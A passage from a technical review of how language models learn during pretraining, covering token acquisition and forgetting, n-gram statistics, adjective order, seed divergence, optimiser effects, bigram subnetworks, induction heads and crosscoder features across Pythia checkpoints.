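Michaelov and colleagues also swapped the corpora, using n-gram counts from OpenWebText for models trained on the Pile and vice versa, and the regression fitted about equally well. The counts therefore measure regularities that large English corpora share, so a good fit is not evidence that a model learned a probability from particular passages. To find out whether a model computes something like a bigram table, researchers have to examine its components, as Chang and Bergen did in 2025 when they identified bigram circuits in Pythia.

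### When individual tokens are learned and forgotten

A model learns to predict some tokens much earlier than others, a difference hidden by averages over many tokens. Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the surprisal of each of their million tokens over the course of training. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the point where its curve first falls halfway from chance surprisal to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, chance surprisal is about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). If a token's curve reaches a low of 3.6 bits, its age of acquisition is the point where the curve first drops to 9.6 bits.

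They also measured forgetting by adding up all the rises in the fitted curve. If surprisal falls from 15 bits to 5, rises to 8 and falls again to 4, the token has a forgetting score of 3. The tokens come from unseen text, so forgetting here does not mean losing a memorised passage. A token's surprisal can even rise while the model's predictions improve overall, if that token was an unlikely one in its context.

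Chang and colleagues then tested how well simple properties of the text predict these measures. The table gives the percentage of variance that token frequency explains alone, the percentage points that 5-gram probability adds, and the percentage that all six predictors explain together. The other four predictors are the length of the context, how common the words in it are, the variety of contexts in which the token appears, and the token's part of speech.

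| Measure | Token frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | All six predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 76.3 | 0.1 | 78.1 |
| Final surprisal | 26.8 | 32.5 | 61.2 |
| Forgetting | 8.3 | 14.9 | 27.2 |
| Fluctuation late in training | 24.8 | 5.0 | 31.5 |
| Difference between runs | 19.5 | 4.2 | 28.1 |

Token frequency accounts for most of the differences in when models acquire tokens, partly because of how acquisition is defined. A token counts as acquired when its surprisal falls to the halfway point, which is never below 7.8 bits. If the model predicts from frequency alone, a token that makes up 1 per cent of the corpus has a surprisal of only 6.6 bits. Such a token therefore counts as acquired as soon as the model has learned how common it is, before the model has learned which contexts make it likely.

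Some tokens had an early age of acquisition although the models never learned to predict them. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were in both the 1 per cent acquired earliest and the 1 per cent with the lowest 5-gram probabilities. Of these, 89 per cent reached their lowest surprisal within the first 1,000 steps and became much less predictable afterwards. For 96 per cent, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5 per cent. When surprisal barely falls, the halfway point is close to chance, so the curve can cross it almost immediately.

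Frequency is a much weaker predictor of forgetting, and 5-gram probability matters more. When a token was likely given the four tokens before it, later training was less likely to disturb the prediction. Chang and colleagues conclude that models learn n-grams early in training, then gradually refine the improbable ones. Tokens with longer contexts had lower final surprisal, but they were learned slightly later and forgotten more. The researchers suggest this may be because predictions that rely on very specific contexts generalise less well.

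Many of the rises and falls occurred in all five runs. The token "lane", in a passage about an app-building tool called fastlane, had a high forgetting score, and its curve had similar peaks and dips each time. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 per cent of other tokens. Each run processed its data in a different order, so the passages a model had just processed cannot explain a shared rise. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after learning others. But the five runs had the same learning-rate schedule, which could explain some of the shared timing.

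### One preference through training: adjective order

English speakers usually say "large wooden box" rather than "wooden large box", though both are grammatical. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) used this preference to study what models learn from word counts. They collected 9,396 sentences containing a noun with two adjectives, swapped the adjectives, and compared the log-probabilities that Pythia models gave to the two versions. They scored each model by how often it gave the original order the higher log-probability.

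Without the surrounding sentence, the 12-billion-parameter model preferred the original adjective order in 88.1 per cent of cases. A simple rule that chooses "large wooden" if that pair is more common in the Pile than "wooden large" was correct in 86.8 per cent. Counts of the full phrase, including the noun, were correct in only 76.7 per cent, probably because many three-word phrases are too rare to count reliably. Two explanations from linguistics also predicted the order less well than the counts of adjective pairs. Placing the more subjective adjective first was correct in 69.3 per cent of cases, and placing the adjective more closely associated with the noun next to it was correct in 62.4 per cent.

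The similar scores don't mean that the model follows the bigram rule. The strength of its preferences had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the bigram counts. Jumelet and colleagues also report that the preferences extended to adjective pairs that the model had not seen in training. The counts can't explain those preferences, so the model must have generalised from other combinations, much as a reader of the invented corpus would guess what follows "a dog".

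The earliest checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model showed no consistent preference for the usual adjective order. The model then acquired one rapidly, and its score was stable after about 2,000 steps, or 1.4 per cent of training. After that, the main change was that the rest of the sentence influenced the preference more. In the finished 12-billion-parameter model, including the rest of the sentence raised the score from 88.1 to 91.7 per cent. Context can matter because people sometimes reverse the usual order for emphasis, as in "Take a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one".

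This fits the general sequence, in which models learn local word patterns before they make full use of context. The exact timing is less certain because Pythia's output layer reorganises during the same early period. The model may therefore have contained some information about adjective order before that information affected the probabilities.

### Word forms and the pull of frequency

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tested when models learn grammatical forms. They wrote roughly 30 pairs of short sentences, such as "I love books." and "I love book.", and compared the probabilities of the two endings in checkpoints of Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The full stop is needed because without it, "I love book" could continue correctly with "clubs". By the end of pretraining, Pythia and OLMo 3 gave the correct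 forms about 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect ones on average.

In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms began to rise before the models had processed 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. The word embeddings started to move towards their final directions later, well after 1 billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn morphology, the forms of words, before meaning.

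These results fit the sequence from frequencies to context, but they do not establish that morphology comes before meaning. Pythia models reach 100 million tokens after about 48 steps, when they are still learning word frequencies. The probability of "books" would rise at that stage even if the model had learned nothing about plurals. The gap between the probabilities of "books" and "book" is better evidence of grammar, but the study did not check how much of that gap n-gram counts could explain. Embeddings can also keep changing after a model has learned to use a word's meaning, and their late settling may partly reflect the falling learning rate.

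Some of the exceptions suggest that frequency can still influence predictions late in training. All the Pythia models preferred "This book is my." to "This book is mine.", and the GPT-2 and OLMo 2 models also had trouble with this item. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues attribute this to how common "is my" is in ordinary text, though they did not count how often it occurs. After "Smiles indicate", Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model preferred "happy" to "happiness", while the models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters chose correctly. This difference could easily be chance, since it comes from one sentence and there was only one run at the largest sizes.

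### How far separate runs agree

Two runs can go through the same stages and still end up giving a word different probabilities. Chang and colleagues found that the surprisals of any two of the five GPT-2 runs had a correlation above 0.95 at every checkpoint after step 1,000. Agreement was highest when the models were closest to unigram frequencies, declined slowly until they approached 5-gram probabilities, and then increased for the rest of training.

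Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) argue in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that correlations can hide disagreement, because two models may rank words identically but differ greatly in confidence. They instead measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full output distributions of pairs of runs. They used five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and averaged the divergence over 4,662 token positions from the Pile's validation text.

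Until about step 16, the training runs hardly differed because they all still gave every token roughly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they became more alike as they learned the same word frequencies. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. At about the same time as this change at step 2,000, the models got better at using earlier text, an improvement researchers associate with induction heads.

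The models' loss fell throughout, including while the runs' predictions were diverging. Suppose the true probability of "sat" in some context is 0.8 and that of "ran" is 0.2. If two runs both give "sat" a probability of 0.5, the divergence between them is zero. If one later gives it 0.7 and the other 0.9, both are closer to the truth, but the divergence has risen to 0.15.

The runs' predictions were most similar for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of", and less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, because each run began with nearly uniform predictions and developed different, more specific ones. The probability a model gives an uncommon word therefore depends partly on the random seed used in training, even when the loss has almost stopped changing.

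In Fehlauer and colleagues' study, the learning rate was still rising during some of the early steps, which may have affected how abruptly the runs converged and separated. Their 410-million-parameter group also includes seed 3, one of the two outliers mentioned earlier, so the average may understate how closely ordinary runs of that size agree late in training.

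## Why are common and simple patterns learned first?

Language models with quite different designs learn word frequencies before they make much use of context. A model small enough to calculate by hand does the same, and working through it explains much of why this happens.

The small model predicts one of two tokens in one of two contexts, A and B. Each token has a bias, a number that the model adds to its logit in every context. Each context also has its own table, with one entry per token. The logit of token v in context c is

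$$z_v(c) = b_v + w_{c,v}$$

Context A makes up 90 per cent of the training data, and token 1 follows it 70 per cent of the time. Context B makes up the other 10 per cent, and token 1 follows it 20 per cent of the time. The overall frequency of token 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.65. Every bias and table entry starts at zero, so the model initially gives both tokens a probability of 0.5.

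Gradient descent raises a logit in proportion to the token's observed probability minus the model's. Averaged over the data, the first update for token 1 is:

- A's entry: 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.5) = +0.18
- B's entry: 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.03
- the shared bias: 0.18 − 0.03 = +0.15

In context B, the logit of token 1 rises by 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12. The token's probability should fall to 0.2, but it rises towards the overall frequency of 0.65 because context A has the most influence on the bias. The table continues the calculation with a step size of 1.

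| Updates | Token 1 in A (target 0.7) | Token 1 in B (target 0.2) | Loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The loss in context B rises at first, even though the average loss falls. After one update the predictions in A are nearly right, so A's upward push on the bias has shrunk to about the size of B's downward push. From the third update onwards, B's push is larger and the bias falls. B's own entry falls the whole time, and after four updates the model is back where it started in B.

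The prediction in B moves in the wrong direction at first only if the two contexts share a bias and A is sufficiently more common. Without the bias, the loss in B would fall from the first update, though slowly. With the bias but equally common contexts, both predictions would move in the right direction immediately. With these target probabilities, A must be more than three times as common as B for B to start in the wrong direction. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a linear classifier, where the loss on rare classes increases at first once the model has a bias term.

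### What the small model leaves out

Real text has thousands of contexts with very unequal frequencies. By Zipf's law, the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that is one large bigram table with no shared bias. They used squared error instead of cross-entropy to make the calculation exact. If π is the frequency of the preceding token and η is the step size, each update multiplies the error in that token's row by 1 − ηπ.

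The most common token limits the step size η, because its row overshoots if the step is too large. If η is 1 divided by that token's frequency, its row is correct after one update. The row for the 100th most common token then needs 69 updates to halve its error, and the row for the 10,000th needs about 6,900. The analysis assumes that every update uses the whole corpus and that both the tokens and their continuations follow the same power law. Its predictions were still close to what Kunstner and Bach measured when they fitted a 32,000-token bigram table to OpenWebText.

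The same reasoning suggests why models learn bigrams before trigrams. Every occurrence of "the cat" is also an occurrence of "cat", so the table entry for the shorter context gets at least as many updates as the entry for the longer one. But a transformer doesn't start with a separate entry for each context, as a table does, so it has to learn to tell contexts apart. Its logits also depend on several layers of weights that multiply one another, whereas the small model's logits are simple sums.

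### Why depth makes strong patterns come first

Saxe and colleagues worked out the effect of that multiplication in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). They studied deep linear networks, which apply several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can represent only the functions a single matrix can, but it learns them differently.

One input, one output and two weights are enough to show the difference. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so the strength of the connection is a = w₁w₂. Suppose training should bring it to s. If the two weights start equal and the steps are very small, gradient descent on the squared error gives

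$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

where a₀ is the starting strength. The rate of change contains a itself, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. A weak connection therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off as it approaches s, which produces an S-shaped curve. It reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). From a start of 0.001, a connection with a target of 2 gets there at time 1.9, and one with a target of 1 at time 3.5. A single weight behaves differently: it reaches the halfway point at time 0.69 whatever its target.

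In a larger network, s becomes the strength of a pattern that links a group of inputs to a group of outputs, which mathematicians call a mode. In text, one mode might link "the" and "a" to the nouns that tend to follow them. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes deep linear networks as learning the correlations between inputs and outputs mode by mode. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe and colleagues found that a network with no hidden layer instead learns essentially all its modes at the same time. Depth can therefore cause a network to learn stronger patterns first, even when the patterns' inputs are equally common.

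The exact solution requires small starting weights, squared error, and inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. Words do not come close to varying equally, because "the" is far more common than "cabinet". The solution also does not cover attention or patterns that a linear mapping cannot express. But it does show that multiplying two small weights is enough to produce long plateaus followed by rapid improvement.

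### Statistics of increasing order

Networks also tend to learn simple statistics of their data before more complex ones, a related tendency called distributional simplicity bias. Refinetti and colleagues (2023), whose work Biderman and colleagues summarise, found this in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of data for each update. The networks first learn differences between the averages of the classes, then covariances, which describe how pairs of features vary together, and only later relationships among three or more features. With images, a network might first use overall brightness and later use how neighbouring pixels vary together.

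Kunstner and colleagues' linear classifier shows why averages are learned early. When its weights are all zero, the first update for each class depends only on how common the class is and on the average inputs. If two equally common classes have the same average image but different correlations between pixels, the first update does not help the classifier distinguish them. A linear classifier would never learn to distinguish them, but a network with hidden layers can learn to do so later in training. This argument is exact only for the first update from zero weights, so it does not establish the order in which later patterns are learned.

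The parallel in text is the progression from unigrams to bigrams to trigrams, which Belrose and colleagues looked for by comparing Pythia with n-gram distributions. It is only a parallel because Refinetti and colleagues' result concerns classifying inputs, and a transformer can't use a trigram until some part of it combines information about two earlier tokens.

### Why transformers linger on short contexts

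Bietti and colleagues (2023) studied that difficulty with artificial sequences. Most tokens followed fixed bigram probabilities, the same in every sequence. But the token that followed certain trigger tokens varied between sequences, so the model had to find it earlier in the same sequence. A small two-layer transformer learned the fixed bigrams quickly and the in-context ones more slowly. A fixed bigram requires only a stored link between two tokens, while an in-context one requires an induction head, which depends on attention in both layers working together.

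*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) offers an explanation for the delay. In the paper's task, each sequence comes from a new, randomly chosen n-gram model, so the transformer has no fixed bigrams to memorise and must count within the sequence. To make a bigram prediction after "cat", for example, it must find every earlier "cat" and tally the tokens that followed.

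Varre and colleagues constructed a simplified two-layer transformer that can do this. Each attention head in the first layer fetches the token a fixed distance back. The second layer looks for earlier positions with the same recent tokens, and averages what came next. If the heads that fetch more distant tokens output zero, the same network makes predictions from a shorter context. The researchers then asked what the gradient would be at such a point. For any weight θ it is

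$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v (p_v - q_v)\,\frac{\partial \ln p_v}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where p is the model's distribution, q is the true one, and the average runs over all sequences. The last factor measures how the predictions respond to a change in the weight.

In the invented corpus from earlier, this average can be zero. "Cat" occurs three times, twice in "the cat sat" and once in "a cat ran". A model that uses only the bigram gives "sat" a probability of 2/3 after every "cat". That is 1/3 too low in both "the cat" cases and 2/3 too high in the "a cat" case, so the errors add up to zero. They would not cancel if some weight affected the predictions after "the cat" and "a cat" differently. But with the relevant heads switched off, a small change to any one weight has the same effect in both cases, so the gradient is zero even though a better solution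 exists.

A point is called stationary when the gradient there is zero. Varre and colleagues call their shorter n-gram solutions near-stationary because the gradient vanishes only in the limit, as both the sequence length and the scale of the weights grow towards infinity. Their proof assumes fixed token vectors that do not overlap, an attention-only network, and a loss averaged over all possible data. Training eventually escapes such a point because of random noise or the curvature of the loss, but the theorem does not establish how long this takes.

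Varre and colleagues also trained the simplified transformer on trigram data, using a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of 32 tokens. Its loss fell in steps. The two first-layer heads first attended equally to all previous tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the token just before the current one, and the model predicted like a bigram counter. One head then shifted to the token two places back, and the loss dropped to the trigram level.

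Near-stationary points explain why a model lingers at a partial solution better than they explain the order in which it learns patterns. Under further assumptions, Varre and colleagues extend the result to solutions that skip the previous token and use only the one before it. Those two tokens are equally informative in their data, so the stationary points give no reason to expect a model to start with the nearer one. In ordinary text, nearby words usually carry more information, which is a reason to expect a model to use them first. Large models also predict many patterns at once, so a plateau in one of them may not appear in the average loss.

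### Rare tokens and the optimiser

The calculations so far mostly assume plain gradient descent, but most language models, including the Pythia suite, were trained with Adam, which adjusts each weight's step using running averages of its recent gradients. If a weight's gradients are consistently tiny, for example because it affects only a rare token, Adam moves it in much larger steps than plain gradient descent would. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient.

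In the two-context model, sign descent keeps the loss in context B from rising, but the model still fits context A first. If the steps are small, the bias for token 1 rises by exactly as much as B's entry falls, so the probability in B stays at 0.5 while the predictions in A improve. Once the predictions in A are nearly right, the bias starts to fall and B's probability moves towards 0.2.

Kunstner and colleagues showed that how well a model learns rare tokens depends heavily on the optimiser. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens into groups by frequency, with each group covering about a tenth of the data. With SGD, the model made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while with Adam it improved on every group. Rare tokens together make up a large share of text, so slow progress on them slows the fall in the average loss.

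Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version of the result for the case where each class has its own input, unrelated to the others. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss on a class with frequency π falls in proportion to 1/(πt), where t is training time. A class that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same low loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency. They acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent, because each input affects only its own weights. Imbalance also does not always slow gradient descent, which quickly fitted imbalanced data that they constructed with examples almost unrelated to one another.

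Later experiments complicate this account. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens. SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, matched Adam when each batch contained 64 sequences, but fell well behind with batches of 1,024. The large-batch gap was widest for rare tokens, but SGD had no extra disadvantage on those tokens in the small-batch runs, even though word frequencies were just as unequal.

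Srećković and colleagues conclude that imbalance alone does not produce the gap between Adam and SGD. Their small-batch runs also made 16 times as many updates from the same amount of text, and the gap narrowed when they trained SGD for longer. These results are compatible with Kunstner and colleagues' claim that gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly, since more updates would give it more time to learn them. But slow learning of rare tokens does not explain why Adam benefits from larger batches and SGD does not.

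In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in both directions to the link between unequal frequencies and Adam's advantage over SGD. On human DNA, which has only five tokens, all almost equally common, SGD still finished about 11 per cent behind Adam. On a set of images with very unequal classes, a modernised network with gradient clipping reduced the gap to about 3 per cent. In a text model, using Adam for the output layer alone closed 69 per cent of the gap. The output layer holds a separate vector for each token, so this result fits the idea that token frequency matters there, but the DNA result shows that something else also contributes.

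These disputes concern how far SGD lags behind Adam, and do not change the finding that frequent tokens are learned faster than rare ones. Both optimisers made faster progress on frequent tokens in every run that Srećković and colleagues split by frequency. Adam reduces the disadvantage of rare tokens but does not remove it.

### Architecture, gradient descent or the text itself?

A preference for common and simple patterns could come from the network's architecture, gradient descent, or the text. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that it comes from the text. Models may favour only frequent patterns, and simple patterns may be frequent because of how the world is or how people collect data.

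Michaelov and colleagues found that transformers, Mamba and RWKV models learn n-grams in the same order, so attention cannot be the cause of that order. The linear theory suggests that depth itself separates strong patterns from weak ones, but this comparison cannot test that because all three architectures are deep.

Evidence about gradient descent is similarly limited. Switching between SGD and Adam changes how quickly a model learns rare tokens, and in the two-context model it determines whether predictions in the rare context get worse before they improve. But both methods follow gradients, so comparing them can't show how a completely different learning method would behave. The stepwise learning in Varre and colleagues' experiment occurred with Adam, so plateaus aren't limited to plain gradient descent.

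In the most direct test of frequency, Kunstner and colleagues trained the same image network on two datasets of similar size. In one, all classes were equally common. In the other, the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k. SGD and Adam performed about equally well on the balanced set, but SGD fell behind on the unbalanced set and made slower progress on rare classes. Frequency must have caused that difference, because the architecture and the training methods were the same. The experiment did not compare simple patterns with complicated ones.

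Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in text because a short sequence is always at least as common as any longer sequence that contains it. Even Varre and colleagues' artificial data do not fully separate them. No token is more common than the others across the whole corpus, so the stages can't come from memorising common tokens. Within a sequence of 32 tokens, however, shorter matches are more frequent than longer ones. If the five tokens were equally likely, a given token would appear about six times and a given pair about once.

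A cleaner test would use a corpus with only two distinct symbols, in which the next symbol depends on whether the previous two are the same. Neither of the previous two symbols alone would help predict the next one, and all four possible pairs could be equally common. A lookup table with an entry for each pair would start learning the rule at once. If a transformer trained on the same data first went through a long plateau, rarity could not explain the delay, which would have to come from the difficulty of learning to combine the two symbols.

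## What forms inside the model as its predictions improve?

A transformer needs only a tiny part of its network to predict the next token from the current token alone. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, about 1.4 million weights are enough to closely reproduce these bigram predictions. That is 0.17 per cent of the model's weights, excluding the embeddings and output layer.

### Bigram subnetworks

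Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found these weights by working out which ones they could delete. They froze the trained model and gave each weight a multiplier between 0, which deletes the weight, and 1, which keeps it. A search then adjusted the multipliers to minimise

$$\text{cross-entropy}(\text{bigram probabilities},\ \text{masked model}) + \lambda \times \text{average multiplier}$$

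The first term is lowest when the remaining network predicts like a bigram table. The second rises with every weight the search keeps, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. Each multiplier is the output of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that becomes steeper during the search until nearly every multiplier is close to 0 or 1. For example, an underlying value of 2 gives a multiplier of 0.88 at first and practically 1 once the sigmoid is ten times as steep. For an underlying value of −0.5, the multiplier falls from 0.38 to 0.007.

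On English web text, the small subnetwork's surprisals correlated at 0.96 with bigram surprisals, compared with 0.63 for the whole model. Chang and Bergen found similar subnetworks in eight Pythia and GPT-2 models. In each model, the match with bigram surprisals stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, so a bigger model does not seem to need a bigger bigram predictor.

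At every checkpoint, the first feed-forward layer contained more of the bigram subnetwork than any other part of the model. That layer seems to turn a description of the current token into a rough prediction of the next. To measure this, Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the input embeddings and to the final states, then calculated how much rotation each map involved. In the largest GPT-2 model they studied, the first layer increased the typical rotation back to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final state from 71 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduced much of this change, while random subnetworks of the same size reproduced far less of it.

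The subnetwork persists after the full model stops predicting like a bigram table. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the subnetwork matched bigram probabilities best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions began to move away from them. The bigram information then became more spread out. Half a million weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses the same weights for subtler predictions.

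They also deleted the subnetwork from the finished models. The loss rose about as much as when they deleted a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the model's own predictions, and the generated text became repetitions of one common token. Deleting a random set of the same size had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the models depend on these weights, but not that they do so for bigram predictions in particular.

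A control experiment is another reason for caution. Chang and Bergen ran the search on a randomly initialised 1-billion-parameter model, with no penalty on size, and still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.90. When they gave the random model the trained embeddings and output layer, the correlation rose to 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the trained model. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the token vectors, and the search can find a way to connect them through random weights. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model first makes a bigram prediction and then refines it.

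### Frequency and association

A bigram probability combines how common a word is with how strongly the previous word suggests it. Taking logarithms separates the two:

$$\ln p(\text{sat} \mid \text{cat}) = \ln p(\text{sat}) + \ln \frac{p(\text{sat} \mid \text{cat})}{p(\text{sat})}$$

The last term is called pointwise mutual information. In the invented corpus of sixteen tokens, "sat" has a unigram probability of 1/8 and a probability of 2/3 after "cat". Its log-probability after "cat", −0.41, is the sum of −2.08 for frequency and +1.67 for association.

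Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes to recover each part from the internal states of two Pythia models. Each probe used the state at a token to estimate how probable that token had been, based on counts from Wikipedia text. The probe's training data included both tokens of each test pair, but never as a pair, so the probe could not succeed by memorising pairs.

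In the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model, linear probes at the best layer reached an R² of 0.89 for word frequency and 0.82 for the full bigram log-probability, but only 0.63 for association alone. For the extra association contributed by the token two places back, R² was 0.18. A probe can therefore score well on bigram or trigram probabilities largely by recovering how common the word is. The lower scores might also mean that the model represents associations in a way a linear probe cannot recover.

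The 410-million-parameter model's predictions were closest to unigram frequencies at step 256, and the 1-billion-parameter model's at step 128. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies, but long afterwards probes could still recover word frequency from the models about as well as before. These results are compatible with the lasting bias towards common words that Michaelov and colleagues found, but because they are correlational, they cannot show that the stored frequencies cause it.

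### How an induction head copies a token

Neither frequency nor association in the training corpus helps much with an unusual surname, but a model can predict the rest of the name if it has already appeared in the text. Consider the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C is a sensible next token because it followed B the first time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how attention heads in two layers can produce this prediction:

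1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position that holds C now also holds a record that B came before.
2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. Only the position that holds C has a record of B, so the head attends mainly to that position.
3. The induction head copies C from there into the residual stream at the second B, which raises the logit of C.

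Attention heads use softmax to divide their attention between positions. If the matching position scores 4 and the other four score 0, the matching position receives 93 per cent of the attention. Without the previous-token head, there would be no records to match, so all five positions would score 0 and receive 20 per cent each. The induction head would then favour A and B over C because A and B each occur twice.

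Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form abruptly early in training. At about the same time, models become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of the input to improve later predictions. The shared timing is only a correlation, but there is causal evidence in small attention-only transformers, where ablating the induction heads damages in-context learning.

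Neither result explains why the heads form so suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by clamping subsets of activations, or holding them at chosen values, throughout training. If supplying one part of the circuit makes the rest form sooner, the lack of that part must have caused some of the delay. The paper identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change, and used them to help explain why the timing of that change depends on the data. Because the clamping took place during training, the evidence concerns how induction heads form as well as what they do afterwards.

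A simple calculation shows how such an interaction can produce a jump. Suppose the strength of the copied prediction is the product of the strengths of three parts. When each part is at 0.1, the product is 0.001. At 0.5 it is 0.125, and at 0.9 it is 0.73. If a researcher clamps one part at 1, the product is already 0.01 when the other two are at 0.1. Weak parts also slow one another's learning, as in the earlier network with two weights.

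### Following features across checkpoints

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) compared circuits across training checkpoints and model sizes. According to Biderman and colleagues, it found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent but the specific neurons were not. A researcher who follows one neuron through training may therefore lose track of a mechanism that the model still has.

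A crosscoder gets round this problem with its shared set of features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model and recorded the activations of a middle layer. The crosscoder's encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths for each token. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the list:

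$$\hat{a}_t(x) = b_t + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_{t,i}$$

Here f_i(x) is the strength of feature i on token x and is the same for every checkpoint, d_{t,i} is the feature's vector at checkpoint t, and b_t is a constant vector. The crosscoder learns by reducing the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the product of each feature's strength and its vector's length. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any one token. It also shrinks a feature's vector almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help. The vector's length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. If a feature for plural nouns has a length of 0 at step 512, 0.5 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 10,000, it formed after step 512 and grew stronger.

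Ge and colleagues studied the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models and found that most of the features fell into two groups. Features in the first group existed in the random starting weights and typically responded to particular tokens. They weakened suddenly around training step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Features in the second group began to form mainly from about step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually.

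Most of the features that formed during training remained for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. They lasted longer than this percentage suggests, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints came before step 10,000. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end of training would be present at only 66 per cent of the checkpoints.

Features also changed direction around step 1,000. A feature's vector before that point was nearly perpendicular to its vector afterwards, and it then turned only gradually. He and colleagues found that Pythia's output layer reorganises in the same period, so the middle and the end of the network change together. Neither finding shows whether one change causes the other or both follow from something else, such as the rising learning rate.

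The date is approximate because Pythia has few checkpoints from this period, and many other open models have even fewer. The first intermediate checkpoint of TinyLlama, a small open model, comes at step 5,000, and SmolLM3's are 40,000 steps apart (He et al.).

### What the early features leave out

Ge and colleagues propose that training has a statistical phase, in which the model learns word and word-pair frequencies, followed by a feature-learning phase. Early in training, the loss fell rapidly toward the entropy of the unigram and bigram distributions, roughly the lowest loss a model could reach with those statistics alone. Few new features formed during this time.

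The crosscoders may have missed some of the early learning, however, because they covered only one middle layer in each model. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks lie mainly in the first feed-forward layer. A model could build much of its bigram predictor there without forming many new features in the middle layer.

Ge and colleagues also measured how features share space. A layer has far fewer dimensions than the crosscoder has features, so the features' vectors have to overlap, which is called superposition. To estimate how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, they divided the squared length of its vector by the total squared overlap of all the features' vectors with its direction. Two features of equal length score 1 each if their vectors are perpendicular and 0.5 each if they point the same way. The total score across all features fell and then rose around the turning point,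 and in the smaller model it reached about 70 per cent of the layer's number of dimensions. They interpret this as the initial features being compressed to make room for new ones, but they did not test that explanation by intervening.

Features that peaked later in training tended to be more complex. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, based on the passages that activated them most. The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which a feature was strongest, so timing accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in complexity.

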